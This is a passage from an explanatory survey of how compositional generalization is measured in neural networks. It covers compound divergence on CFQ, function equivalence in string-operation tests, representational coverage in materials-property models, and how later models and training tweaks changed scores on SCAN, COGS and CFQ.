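The different exponents matter a good deal. Take a data set with only two compounds, whose frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1 in training and 0.1 and 0.9 in the test. With an exponent of 0.5, each term of the sum is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so the coefficient is 0.6 and the divergence is 0.40. With an exponent of 0.1, the terms are 0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 ≈ 0.125 and 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9 ≈ 0.722. They add up to 0.847, so the divergence is only about 0.15. The next table keeps the test frequencies at 0.1 and 0.9 and varies how often the second compound occurs in training:

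| Share of training data with the compound that fills 90% of the test | Divergence, exponent 0.1 | Divergence, exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 0% | 0.87 | 0.68 |

With the exponent of 0.1, most of the increase comes in the last step, when the compound disappears from training altogether. Keysers and colleagues chose this exponent because they think whether a compound occurs in training at all matters more than whether its frequencies match. For atoms they want the frequencies to match closely, so they use an exponent of 0.5, which penalizes a mismatch much sooner.

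### Searching for the hardest split

To use these formulas, one has to know the atoms and compounds of every example. Keysers and colleagues therefore generated their own data set, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). It contains 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, such as "Which male person was a sibling of Andrew Klavan?" The model must translate each question into a formal query that retrieves the answer from Freebase, a public database. A program built each question by applying some of 443 rules (SCAN needs only 38) and recorded which rules it applied and how they fitted together. The rules are the atoms, and connected pieces of this record are the compounds. A compound that nearly always occurs inside one particular larger compound gets a weight close to zero, so that the same combination does not count twice.

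A greedy search then divides the questions, starting with empty training and test sets and adding questions to them in turn. At each step it picks the question that keeps both divergences as close as possible to their targets, and it sometimes removes a question when it gets stuck. Since the first question is chosen at random, repeated runs produce different splits. Keysers and colleagues capped the atom divergence at 0.02 and made the compound divergence as high as they could, reaching about 0.7 on CFQ.

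Splits chosen by intuition had much lower compound divergence than the maximum-divergence splits. Withholding all the questions with long queries from training gave a compound divergence of 0.18 on CFQ. Another method groups the queries into patterns by blanking out the names and properties, then puts each pattern entirely in training or entirely in the test set. Its compound divergence was only 0.008, almost the same as for a random split. The maximum-divergence splits were also hard to recognize by eye. Keysers and colleagues printed twenty random training questions and twenty random test questions from one of them, and the two lists look much alike.

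After training on about 96,000 questions, three networks of the time (an LSTM and two kinds of Transformer) answered 97.4% to 98.5% of the test questions correctly under random splits, but only 14.9% to 18.9% under maximum-divergence splits. On SCAN, their accuracy was at least 99.9% under random splits and 1.1% to 6.1% under maximum-divergence splits.

One of the questions the networks failed on was "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for two films. The search had put 1,432 questions that joined two verbs in this way and 909 that joined two objects into the training data, but none that did both. The networks produced a query for a male director who had directed both films and edited M0, leaving out the condition that he had also edited M1.

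Keysers and colleagues also made splits at intermediate levels of divergence, in steps of 0.1. Across all the splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy (R²), while the difference in length between training and test examples accounted for only 11% to 22%. So for these networks and this data set, compound divergence, which can be calculated before any training, predicted most of the loss in accuracy.

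Compound divergence predicted average accuracy better than accuracy on individual splits. The three maximum-divergence splits of CFQ had compound divergences of 0.69, 0.71 and 0.70. On the first, the networks scored between 29% and 37%. Since the average over all three was below 20%, the other two must have averaged roughly 10%. The search for splits can reach the same divergence by separating different compounds, and some of these evidently affect accuracy more than others.

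The measure also helps to interpret older tests. Keysers and colleagues calculated an atom divergence of 0.08 for SCAN's "jump" split, four times their limit. The mismatch in atoms may therefore have contributed to the network's near-total failure there, along with the missing combinations. But the much easier "turn left" split had an atom divergence of 0.07, so the atoms cannot explain most of the difference in the network's performance on the two splits.

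More training data reduced the errors but did not remove the effect of compound divergence. *-CFQ* (Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues, 2020) enlarged the data set and trained Transformers of a fixed size on up to almost 900,000 questions. Even then, a moderate compound divergence of 0.2 produced about ten times as many errors as a random split.

### Where compound divergence misleads

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, dispute that compound divergence explains why some tests are hard. They made more varied versions of COGS and over a hundred variants of SCAN, changing how many different rules the training data used to build each type of phrase. For example, one rule builds noun phrases such as "a cat" and another builds "a cat on a mat". Transformers handled new combinations better when more rules built the relevant type of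 phrase. This held equally for new sentence structures and for familiar words in new positions. They see this benefit of diversity as contradicting the link between high divergence and low accuracy.

The divergence can rise even when the training data contain everything the test requires. Suppose that half of the training data matches the test exactly and the other half consists of compounds that never occur in the test. The formula then gives a divergence of 1 − 0.5^0.1, or about 0.07. If the extra compounds fill 99% of the training data, the divergence rises to 0.37. In both cases, the added variety may even help the model.

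The two findings are compatible because they come from different kinds of comparison. Keysers and colleagues compared splits of one data set, while Moisio and colleagues compared data sets that differed in variety. Compound divergence seems more trustworthy for ranking splits of the same data set than for ranking different data sets.

A more basic restriction is that the method assumes one understands how the examples are generated, as van Zee (2020) states in a Google blog post about the work, also titled *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. This holds for CFQ because a program generated the questions from known rules. Nobody has a complete list of rules for ordinary English text or photographs of fruit, so a researcher applying the measure there must first choose the atoms, and another researcher could reasonably choose different ones.

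### Different steps, same function

Compound divergence depends only on how the inputs or the outputs are built. As Moisio and colleagues point out, it leaves out the mapping from inputs to outputs, which is what the model has to learn. Two examples can be built quite differently and still require the same mapping.

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, studied this problem with short programs that apply several operations in sequence to a string of letters. "Filter" keeps only the vowels, "sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order, and "mode" returns the most frequent letter, breaking ties alphabetically.

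The sequence filter, mode, sort turns "banana" into "aaa", then "a", then "a" again. The sequence mode, sort, filter gives "a" at every step, so the final answer is the same. The two sequences give different answers for "pepper". Filtering first leaves "ee", and the answer is "e". Taking the mode first gives "p", which the filter then removes because it is not a vowel.

Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences F and F′ composition equivalent on a set of inputs if F(x) = F′(x) for every input x in that set. The two sequences above are equivalent on strings whose most frequent letter is a vowel. Other sequences are equivalent on every input. Sorting never changes which letter is the most frequent, so the six orders of these three operations compute only two functions. The result is the most frequent vowel if filter comes before mode, and the most frequent letter, provided it is a vowel, if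 mode comes first. A split that trains on filter, sort, mode and tests on sort, filter, mode therefore tests a new sequence that computes the same function as the training sequence.

To find out how much this matters, the researchers trained small Transformers on sequences of six operations, which can come in 720 orders. They first ran the sequences on 1,000 random inputs and linked any two that gave the same output at least 1% of the time. They then grouped sequences connected by a chain of links, which gave 14 classes. No test sequence appeared in the training data, but what they call direct models, which learn only from the final output, reached an accuracy of 0.70 when every test sequence had a relative from its class in training, compared with 0.04 when no class occurred in both sets.

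The result depends on how strictly one defines a match:

| Agreement needed to link two sequences | Accuracy, no classes shared | Accuracy, all classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| 75% | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.84 | 0.91 |

At the 95% agreement level, two sequences that agree on 90% of inputs can fall into separate classes. A split with no shared classes may therefore still contain many near-equivalents. The models score 0.84 on a test that looks completely new by that definition.

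This experiment alone does not prove that equivalence caused the high scores, because withholding a class probably also changes which operations come last. In the two classes that Pruthi and colleagues show in detail, the sequences tend to end with the same operations. A second experiment avoids this problem. Each of its six operations replaced every letter with another according to its own fixed, random code, so practically every sequence computed a different function. The researchers then split the sequences at random. The direct models learned the training sequences and could usually apply them to new strings, but they got none of the unseen sequences right, even those with only two operations.

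The researchers next added an operation that does nothing and used it to pad all the sequences to the same length. Accuracy on unseen sequences became nearly perfect. Moving the empty operation to another position creates a new sequence that computes the same function, and the split contained many such pairs. A designer who added padding for technical reasons could therefore raise the score from zero to nearly 100%.

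Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a test combination should count as unseen only if it computes a function that no training combination computes. This rule is sensible for testing whether a model can produce new behaviour. But even with every class shared, the models scored 0.70 rather than 1, so recognizing an old function in a new sequence was not trivial for them, and a test can legitimately measure that ability. The rule is also hard to apply outside small artificial worlds, because no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function. Checking a sample of inputs, as Pruthi and colleagues did, gives an estimate.

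### Familiar operations in unfamiliar places

A test sequence can also be new because of where its operations stand. Pruthi and colleagues use the term module coverage for the extent to which each operation, or module, appears in the same positions and next to the same neighbours in the training and test data. They measure gaps in coverage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one position is

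Σ p_test × ln(p_test / p_train)

where the sum runs over the operations. Suppose there are two operations, and the one that comes first in 90% of test sequences comes first in only 10% of training sequences. The sum is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the frequencies match, it is zero. If the test puts an operation in a position where training never had it, the divergence is infinite. The researchers average this figure over all positions and make a separate calculation for pairs of neighbouring operations.

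Accuracy fell steadily as the divergence in positions grew, both for direct models and for step-by-step models, which trained on the result of every operation as well as the final output. When the length stayed the same, the step-by-step models handled unseen sequences almost perfectly, even with the random letter codes on which the direct models scored zero. So small Transformers could combine known operations into new functions when the training data showed the intermediate results. But when the number of operations in the test differed greatly from the number in training, the step-by-step models failed too. Changing the length also changes which operations appear in which positions, and Pruthi and colleagues attribute most of the failure to this change in positions.

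On the string operations, the step-by-step models sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate results, which suggests that they had learned a shortcut based on equivalences. With the letter codes, which allow no such shortcuts, the final answer was right exactly as often as the whole chain of steps. An evaluator who checks only final answers would overestimate how well the models carry out the procedure.

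In a more realistic test, Pruthi and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems that includes several people's solutions to the same problem. The task was to predict a program's output. They picked nine problems with six solutions each and further trained Llama 3-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, on a mixture of programs. In different runs, the mixture included four of the six solutions for none, five or all nine of the problems, while the total number of training examples stayed the same. Accuracy on the remaining solutions rose substantially as more of the problems appeared in training, but it improved only slightly for problems that did not appear. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the function names with random strings, so the model was not simply recognizing names.

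This evidence is weaker than that from the artificial strings because it covers only nine problems, and solutions to the same problem can share fragments of code as well as a function. Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement. Still, the case shows that a test can consist entirely of programs absent from training and yet mostly require behaviour the model has practised.

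### Coverage in the model's own representation

Equivalence and divergence both require some knowledge of how the data are generated. A third approach uses the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers into which a neural network turns its inputs. Similar lists usually lead to similar predictions, so one can check whether a test case's representation lies in a region dense with training cases or in an empty one.

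Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, applied this idea to more than 700 systematic splits. The models predicted properties of crystalline materials, chiefly formation energy, the energy gained or lost when the elements combine. Each split withheld every material with a given feature, such as containing a certain element, containing any element from one row or column of the periodic table, or having a certain kind of symmetry. The researchers used three databases, the largest with about a million entries, and five kinds of model, from simple decision trees to a language model.

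Most of the tests turned out to be easy. When the researchers withheld one element at a time from one of the databases, ALIGNN, a neural network that treats a crystal as a web of connected atoms, achieved an R² above 0.95 on 85% of the elements, and decision trees did so on 68%. (R² measures how well predictions match the true values. A perfect model scores 1, and a bad one can score below 0.) The models failed mostly on nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. Withholding types of symmetry caused even less trouble.

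A model can predict the energies of magnesium compounds without having trained on any, but most of these models are given magnesium's attributes rather than just its name. These include its electronegativity (how strongly it attracts electrons) and its place in the periodic table, and many of the training elements have similar attributes. The symmetry tests have a similar weakness. A slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into one that belongs to another symmetry class, so removing all the cubic crystals leaves very similar structures in the training data. Near-duplicates like these are a known problem with random splits, and this systematic split did not remove them either.

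To check this explanation, Li and colleagues compressed each model's representation into a two-dimensional map and estimated how densely the training materials filled the area around each test material. They called a test material representationally out-of-distribution if this density was below a fixed threshold. When they withheld magnesium compounds from training, 76% of the test materials lay inside the region covered by the training data. When they withheld oxygen compounds, 87% lay outside it, and the R² for those was close to 0. The few oxygen compounds inside the region had an R² above 0.9. The density estimate could therefore help separate good predictions from bad ones within the oxygen test, where every material had the same label, "contains oxygen".

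The same method casts doubt on a prominent claim about GNoME, a set of large networks that has found millions of stable crystals. In 2023, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, by Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, reported that GNoME had acquired out-of-distribution abilities as it grew, including on materials with more than four different elements. Li and colleagues trained a model only on materials with fewer than five elements and found that 92% of those with five or more fell inside the region the model already covered. The error on materials with five or more elements was even lower than on an ordinary random test, and it declined gradually as the training data grew. These results don't diminish GNoME's discoveries, but they suggest that counting elements is a poor way to decide whether a material is new to a model.

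Whether a material was inside or outside the covered region also predicted how more training data would affect the error. Enlarging the training set steadily reduced the errors on materials inside the region, but it helped little or did harm on those outside. In the largest database, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials without hydrogen made the error on hydrogen compounds five times as large. This is good evidence that the region's boundary marks a real difference, because the researchers did not use errors or training size to draw it.

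The exact position of the line is less certain. It depends on a chosen threshold and on a flat map that inevitably distorts distances in the original representation. Li and colleagues note that density and error do not match perfectly for individual materials. The measure also requires a trained model, so unlike compound divergence, it cannot be calculated in advance, and its result may change from one model to the next. For example, the language model in the study received element names as text, without the chemical attributes, so an element absent from its training was a new word with no obvious neighbours. It did well on random tests but was the worst performer on most of the withheld elements.

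Later work on materials also found that a new category is not always a hard one. In *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026) studied layered crystals with other atoms between the layers. They combined networks pretrained on other materials with a simple regression method. Its typical error was 0.055 electronvolts per atom on a random split, 0.099 on crystals with unfamiliar layers, and 0.205 on crystals whose energies lay outside the training range. Among the unfamiliar layers, the worst errors clustered in a few cases, such as graphite, whose bonding had few similar examples in the data. Sugiura and Mizoguchi conclude that their method can extend a trend from the training data but fails where the chemistry changes abruptly. They reached this conclusion after inspecting the failures, so it explains the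 errors better than it would have predicted them.

### Novelty depends on the description

Compound divergence requires a list of atoms, composition equivalence requires a set of inputs and a standard for agreement, and the materials study requires a model with its own way of representing a crystal. Changing any of these can make the same test cases count as familiar instead of new.

In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to calculate sin(x), a wave that repeats every 2π. The training values of x ran from −π to π and the test values from π to 3π, entirely outside the training range. On the test, the network's average error was 155.9% of the typical size of the correct answer. The researchers then gave an identical network sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs in place of x. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and adding 2π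 to x leads back to the same point. Described this way, the test values cover the same circle as the training values. The error fell to 0.3%, although both networks had done equally well within the training range.

The second network had an easy task, since one of its inputs was already the answer. But the better description was better only because the wave really does repeat. Aguilar and colleagues also considered a polynomial, a sum of powers of x, that stays within about 1% of the sine wave between −π and π but moves rapidly away from it outside that range. If the polynomial had generated the data, the second network's predictions would have been off by 99.8%. The researchers proved that when random noise in the data is large compared with the difference between two such candidates, no test on data from the training range can reliably identify the correct one. In that case, anyone who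 calls the test values familiar is assuming something about the world that the training data cannot confirm.

A description can also leave out what is new about a test set. If the fruit wholesaler's staff label wax pears as pears, a test set of wax fruit can contain the same atoms and compounds as the training data, in the same proportions, so its compound divergence is zero. A network's internal representation might separate wax fruit from real fruit if the shine of the wax affects that representation, but no calculation based on the labels can detect the difference.

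## What did it show when later models solved these tests?

Within two years of SCAN's publication, some systems could carry out every withheld "jump" command. Scores on COGS's gaps more than doubled in 2021, and scores on CFQ's hardest splits, which hardly moved at first, have since quadrupled. These gains may mean that models became better at combining familiar parts, or that researchers found a way to handle one well-known gap. The score alone doesn't show which, but testing the same kind of model again with a different gap, notation or set of words helps.

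### Networks built for SCAN

Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, designed a network to address SCAN's "jump" gap. It processes each command in two streams. One gives each word a meaning regardless of its neighbours, so "jump" always maps to JUMP. The other tracks word order and selects which word's meaning to use at each step of the output. The network can then apply what it learns about "twice" from "run twice" to "jump". Over 25 training runs, the median score on the withheld "jump" commands was 91.0%, but the mean was 78.4% because some runs went badly. On the split that withholds long outputs, the network scored 15.2%, no better than ordinary recurrent networks.

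Russin and colleagues note that a learner who has never seen "jump" with an adverb could reasonably conclude that "jump twice" is not a valid command. Their design rules out this conclusion in advance. Whether that helps on other tasks depends on whether meaning and order can be separated as cleanly there.

Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, tried this out on CFQ, the collection of questions to be turned into database queries. They chose CGPS, a network almost identical to Russin's that had done even better on SCAN. They also tested T5, a language model from Google. T5 is pretrained, which means that it had already learned from a huge collection of English web text, by filling in missing words, before anyone trained it on SCAN or CFQ. Their table of results includes these:

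| Model | SCAN, "jump" in combinations | SCAN, long outputs | SCAN, maximum divergence | CFQ, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (LSTM) with attention | 0.0% | 14.1% | 6.1% | 14.9% |
| Transformer | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 17.8% |
| CGPS | 98.8% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 7.1% |
| T5, small, without pretraining | 1.4% | 19.4% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| T5, small | 84.1% | 10.9% | 6.9% | 28.0% |
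| T5, largest | 98.3% | 2.0% | 9.1% | 40.9% |

The specialized network, CGPS, did worse on CFQ than the general networks it had beaten on SCAN. It also fell behind them at moderate compound divergence, so the difficulty of the hardest splits does not explain the result. Its design assumes that every output symbol comes from some input word. That is true of SCAN but not of database queries, so Furrer and colleagues had to pad the questions with extra symbols to make the network run. This mismatch may explain some of the failure, but it arose because the designers had built a fact about SCAN into the network.

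Two other systems of the time, LANE and Synth, scored 100% on the SCAN splits they were tested on, including long outputs. Furrer and colleagues expected both to need substantial changes before they could run on CFQ. Five years later, *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality* (2025) similarly reported that many methods with near-perfect scores on SCAN and COGS either add training data or drastically change the architecture, in ways that nobody has shown to work at scale beyond these tests.

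Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) warned early on, in *Jump to better conclusions*, that SCAN might be easy to pass for the wrong reasons. They noticed that one can translate a SCAN command phrase by phrase, moving a pointer along it, without remembering the actions already produced. To check this, they removed the connection that feeds a network's previous output back into it. On the "turn left" split, the network without it scored 90.8%, against 59.1% for the intact one.

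They then reversed the task. In the reversed version, NACS, the network receives the actions and has to find a command that produces them. Four left turns can be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", and a network that has begun one of these has to keep track of which one. The intact network scored 55.9% on the reversed "turn left" split, and the severed one scored 16.9%. With eight "jump" commands added to the training data, the severed network reached 99.0% on SCAN and 3.2% on NACS. A network without memory of its output was bound to do poorly on NACS, so these results mainly show how little SCAN requires.

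Bastings and colleagues also repeated Lake and Baroni's translation experiment with the invented word "daxy". They used more standard training practices and an attention mechanism, which lets a network look back at individual input words. The share of correct translations rose from 12.5% to 70.8%, so part of the original failure came from the way the network was set up.

### A stopping rule worth thirty points

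The same was true of COGS on a larger scale. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, the standard practice of ending training once a network stops improving on ordinary sentences. But networks master the ordinary sentences of COGS early, and their performance on the gaps keeps improving long after that. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) turned off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else. The Transformer's score on the gaps rose from 35% to 65%. It reached 81% with a different learning rate and a different way of scaling the numbers that represent words and their positions.

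In-distribution tests did not reveal any of this. Models scored 100% on ordinary sentences with all three ways of scaling the numbers, but 78%, 62% and 80% on the gaps. The original set-up was also fragile. When Csordás and colleagues changed the random seed in the published code from 1 to 2, the score on the gaps fell to 2.5%.

COGS has no validation set for its 21 gaps between training and test, so the researchers had to use the test sentences to study how their settings affected performance. With 21,000 test sentences, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about one percentage point, so luck cannot explain much of the gain. The settings may still suit these 21 gaps better than others. On CFQ's maximum-divergence splits, similar changes raised average accuracy only from 19% to 20%.

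Transformers usually label each symbol with its absolute position, so a network trained on SCAN outputs of up to 22 actions has never used position 23. Csordás and colleagues instead used relative positions, which record how far apart two symbols are. When the training data included outputs of up to 26 actions, one of their networks got every command with a longer output right. With the original limit of 22, it got 20% right.

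Of the 3,920 long commands, 3,144 contain a phrase that the original limit removes from training, such as "jump around left thrice". A network that got only the other commands right would score 19.8%. Several quite different networks scored close to this: 20.3% for CGPS, 19.4% for the small T5 without pretraining, and exactly 19.8%, with no variation between runs, for a Transformer variant in Furrer and colleagues' table. We can't tell from the totals which commands each network got right, but they suggest that some designs could handle the extra length by 2021 and failed because the combination was missing from training.

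### The zeros in COGS

A model that solved all 18 kinds of lexical gap in COGS and none of the three kinds of structural gap would score 86%. The better models score a little below that, so it is important to know why models score zero on the structural gaps.

For two of the three, the reason is largely the notation. The formulas in COGS number each word by its position, and the deeply nested test sentences are longer than any in training, so the correct answers contain numbers the network has never produced. Moisio and colleagues consider these two tasks practically impossible for networks of this kind. Kim and Linzen's scores of zero on them are therefore weak evidence about whether the networks can handle nesting.

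The third structural gap tests modified subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned", after training only on modified objects. The subject usually comes at the start of a sentence, so in the training formulas a low position number never goes with a modifier, and networks learn this accidental pattern as a rule. ReCOGS, a 2023 revision of COGS, broke the pattern by adding filler words such as "um" and by moving phrases to the front ("The box in the tent Emma was sold"). Moisio and colleagues report that this raised accuracy on the gap from 0% to 20.5%. The notation therefore caused part of the failure, though apparently not most of it.

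Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) argue in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* that the training data for the modifier task do not determine the right answer. They compare it with a task they call GenPROPER, in which a name such as "Paula" appears in training only on its own and must then serve as a subject or an object. On the ReCOGS versions, a small Transformer scored 92% on GenPROPER and 1% on the modifier task. In their view, GenPROPER only requires the network to recognize that Paula is a name, because the training data include other names in every position.

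Two experiments support this account. A word's entry in the training data pairs it with a short formula. When Jabbar and colleagues gave Paula a formula shaped like a verb's, accuracy on Paula as a subject dropped from 92% to 3%. When they restored the formula but removed every name from subject position in training, accuracy was 22%. So the easy task becomes hard when a whole category is missing from a position. The modifier task has this gap, and a network might infer a restriction from it. English does have such restrictions. For example, one can say "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat".

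Moisio and colleagues think this sets the bar too low, because people readily understand sentence structures that are new to them. They added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data in both positions: phrases with adjectives, with relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") and so on. They never added the withheld structure itself. Each row of this table includes the additions above it, and the scores are averages over 12 training runs:

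| Training data | Accuracy on modified subjects |
|---|---|
| COGS, enlarged with more sentences of the old kinds | 1.7% |
| + phrases like "a dog eating a bone" | 16.8% |
| + adjectives | 26.0% |
| + relative clauses | 55.4% |
| + plurals | 69.3% |
| + more verb tenses | 73.3% |
| + two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The same is true of SCAN. With 90 nonsense verbs in the training data, accuracy on the withheld "jump" commands rose from almost nothing to as much as 93%, although the training set stayed about the same size. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues had already reached near-perfect scores on this test by making simple changes to the training data (*Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, 2022).

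These results are strong evidence against the idea that Transformers cannot handle new structures. They also make it hard to call the modifier task unanswerable, since a network can solve it without seeing any examples of the withheld structure. A narrower version of the argument in Jabbar and colleagues' paper still holds, because the original COGS training data gave a network with no other training very little evidence to generalize from. The scores of zero depended on both the network and the data set, though many readers attributed them to the network alone.

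### Practising on invented languages

Meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks to get better at learning new ones, also produced high scores. Brenden Lake applied it to SCAN in 2019, as Furrer and colleagues describe. In each training episode, he shuffled which command stood for which action, so that "jump" might mean LOOK, and gave the network a few examples of the current pairing. During testing, he gave it the true pairing. The network got 99.9% of the withheld "jump" commands right, but only 16.6% of the long commands.

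So the network had already been trained in the skill that the "jump" split was meant to test, which was using a word with a newly assigned meaning in familiar constructions. Furrer and colleagues point out that building such episodes requires a family of grammars known to resemble the one in the test. Lake and Baroni's 2023 network had been trained in a similar way, and most of its test languages reused a set of operations from training.

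*A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) presents a system that scores 99.59% on SCAN after training on randomly generated grammars and never on SCAN itself. Its users must supply a specification of SCAN's grammar, so the system applies rules it did not have to discover.

These results still have value. People who work out what "dax twice" means also draw on years of experience with words, and meta-learning gives a network some experience of that sort. But SCAN was meant to test what a network could learn from the benchmark's training commands alone, and these scores don't measure that.

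### Solving a long task in short pieces

A model can also avoid the gap between training and test commands by breaking a new command into familiar steps. Given "jump around left thrice", it can write out the actions for "jump around left" and then repeat them three times. Language models now routinely work this way, either because they are prompted to or because their developers trained them to write out their reasoning.

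Writing out the steps of a problem does not guarantee that a model solves each step using only the information it needs. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of working on nested problems such as add(square(double(2)), 1). One model wrote all its steps in a single running text and could look back at everything. The other started a fresh text for each subproblem and passed back only the answer. Given enough training examples, the two did equally well on problems from the same source as the training data. When the problems were modestly longer, the first model's accuracy collapsed, while the second stayed accurate. If an intermediate value happens to equal the final answer throughout training, for instance, a model that can see the value may learn to copy it.

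In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) applied the same principle to practical tasks. Their program keeps a long document out of a language model's input and lets the model write code and call copies of itself on short passages. After training on short tasks, the combined system handled tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the bare model improved less. In the most extreme case, the training texts had at most 64,000 tokens (pieces of words) and the test texts had two to four million. They attribute the system's gains to each call looking familiar to the model, even when the overall task does not.

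If that is right, the system generalizes without requiring much generalization from its neural network. This hardly matters to someone who only wants the task done, but a good score from such a system is little help in predicting how the network would handle a new combination that nobody can break into familiar pieces.

### Where language models stand

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) provides the most useful recent figures. Fu and Liu took two mid-sized pretrained language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, and trained them on the training part of each test. The table compares their results with the earlier ones. Ranges cover different models or training methods.

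| Test | Original studies, 2018–2020 | Pretrained T5, 2020 | Small Transformers with better settings, 2021 | Llama and Qwen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, long outputs | 21% | 2–14% | 20% | 12–23% |
| SCAN, "turn left" in combinations | 90% | 62–88% | – | 69–79% |
| COGS, all gaps | 16–35% | – | 81% | 81–84% |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | 15–19% | 28–41% | 20% | 79–84% |

General-purpose models have made large progress on CFQ. But on COGS, two language models with billions of parameters do about as well as a small Transformer trained from scratch. On SCAN, the same two models do no better than the recurrent networks of 2018 on long outputs, and worse on the "turn left" split.

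Fu and Liu also compared two training methods. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the correct output symbol by symbol. In reinforcement learning, it produces whole answers and receives a reward for good ones. Reinforcement learning did better on every test, though mostly by a few points. The largest gain was on SCAN's long outputs, where Llama rose from 12% to 23%. But when the models had ten tries per command and any correct try counted as a success, the two methods were nearly level at about 24%. Reinforcement learning had mainly made the model more likely to produce on its first try an answer it could already reach in several. After fine-tuning, the models' errors on CFQ also contained more of the fragments that were common in the training outputs, so the models seem to have repeated familiar fragments instead of forming new combinations.

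Scores of 20% can hide a lot of partial success, because SCAN counts an answer as correct only if the entire sequence is right. On the test's long outputs, Llama's answers matched the correct pattern of actions at 92% of positions on average.

The strongest models of 2026 are far more capable than these two, but their scores on SCAN or COGS would be hard to interpret. As *COGITAO* (2025) points out for its own visual puzzles, a compositional split tests what a model does given a known body of training data, and the developers of the leading models do not disclose their training data.

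### Words the model had already met

One split of COGS excludes sentences with "hedgehog" as an object from the training set, but web text often describes people seeing, feeding and photographing hedgehogs. A pretrained model that handles "The baby liked the hedgehog" may be using a combination that appeared many times in its pretraining data.

In 2022, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky measured the effect by replacing "hedgehog" and the other restricted words in COGS with invented strings such as "bahufowu". They first checked that none of the strings occurred in T5's pretraining text. T5's score on the gaps fell from 83% with the English words to between 64% and 69% with the invented strings. In a stricter version, they added new symbols to T5's vocabulary, for which it had no prior representation. T5 then scored 32% with the best method of choosing the symbols' starting values and 6% with two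 other methods. They concluded that earlier studies had substantially overestimated how well pretrained models generalize.

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended the experiment and again found that new words sharply lowered the scores of pretrained models but not of models trained from scratch.

The scores support the conclusion, but their cause is less clear. The researchers also tested the substitute words in roles that *had* occurred in training. With invented strings, T5 got 70% to 78% of those sentences right, compared with 74% to 80% of the sentences that put the same words in new roles. So it had trouble with the strings themselves, but no extra trouble with the new combinations. With the brand-new symbols, it scored 79% in familiar roles and only 37% in new ones. But a smaller T5 without pretraining scored 75% overall in the same test, while the pretrained version scored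 28%. It seems that a network pretrained on one vocabulary handles symbols from outside it badly, which is a different weakness from being unable to combine words.

There is also direct evidence that pretraining teaches something more general than particular combinations of English words. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found significant gains on SCAN and COGS even when models were pretrained only on text in other languages or only on computer code. Code is unlikely to contain many sentences with "hedgehog" as the object. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made results worse. Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps by giving similar words similar representations. This would explain why T5 nearly solved the "jump" split, on which the 2018 network had failed to group "jump" with "run" and "walk".

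Current models may simply have memorized the tests. SCAN, COGS and CFQ have been on the internet for years, answers included, and some language models can reproduce whole questions from other published tests. The low scores on SCAN in 2026 make it unlikely that Llama and Qwen had memorized that test, but memorization is harder to rule out for the high scores on CFQ. Substitute words would help detect memorization too, because they change the correct answers along with the questions.

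Researchers seem to have solved the problem of lexical gaps. Longer training, more varied data and pretraining on unrelated text all help, and none of these builds in the answer to a particular split. The gain on CFQ is probably real too, though nobody knows how much of it would remain if the vocabulary changed. The perfect scores of systems designed around SCAN are much less impressive. Once the "jump" split was public, designers knew which assumption a network lacked and could build it in, as CGPS illustrates. Chollet's worry about benchmarks whose tasks developers know in advance applies closely here.

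### Testing without a withheld part

Some researchers have concluded that withholding data from a pretrained model is no longer possible. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this problem combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. They instead show a model a complete data set and ask it to write a program that reproduces the data.

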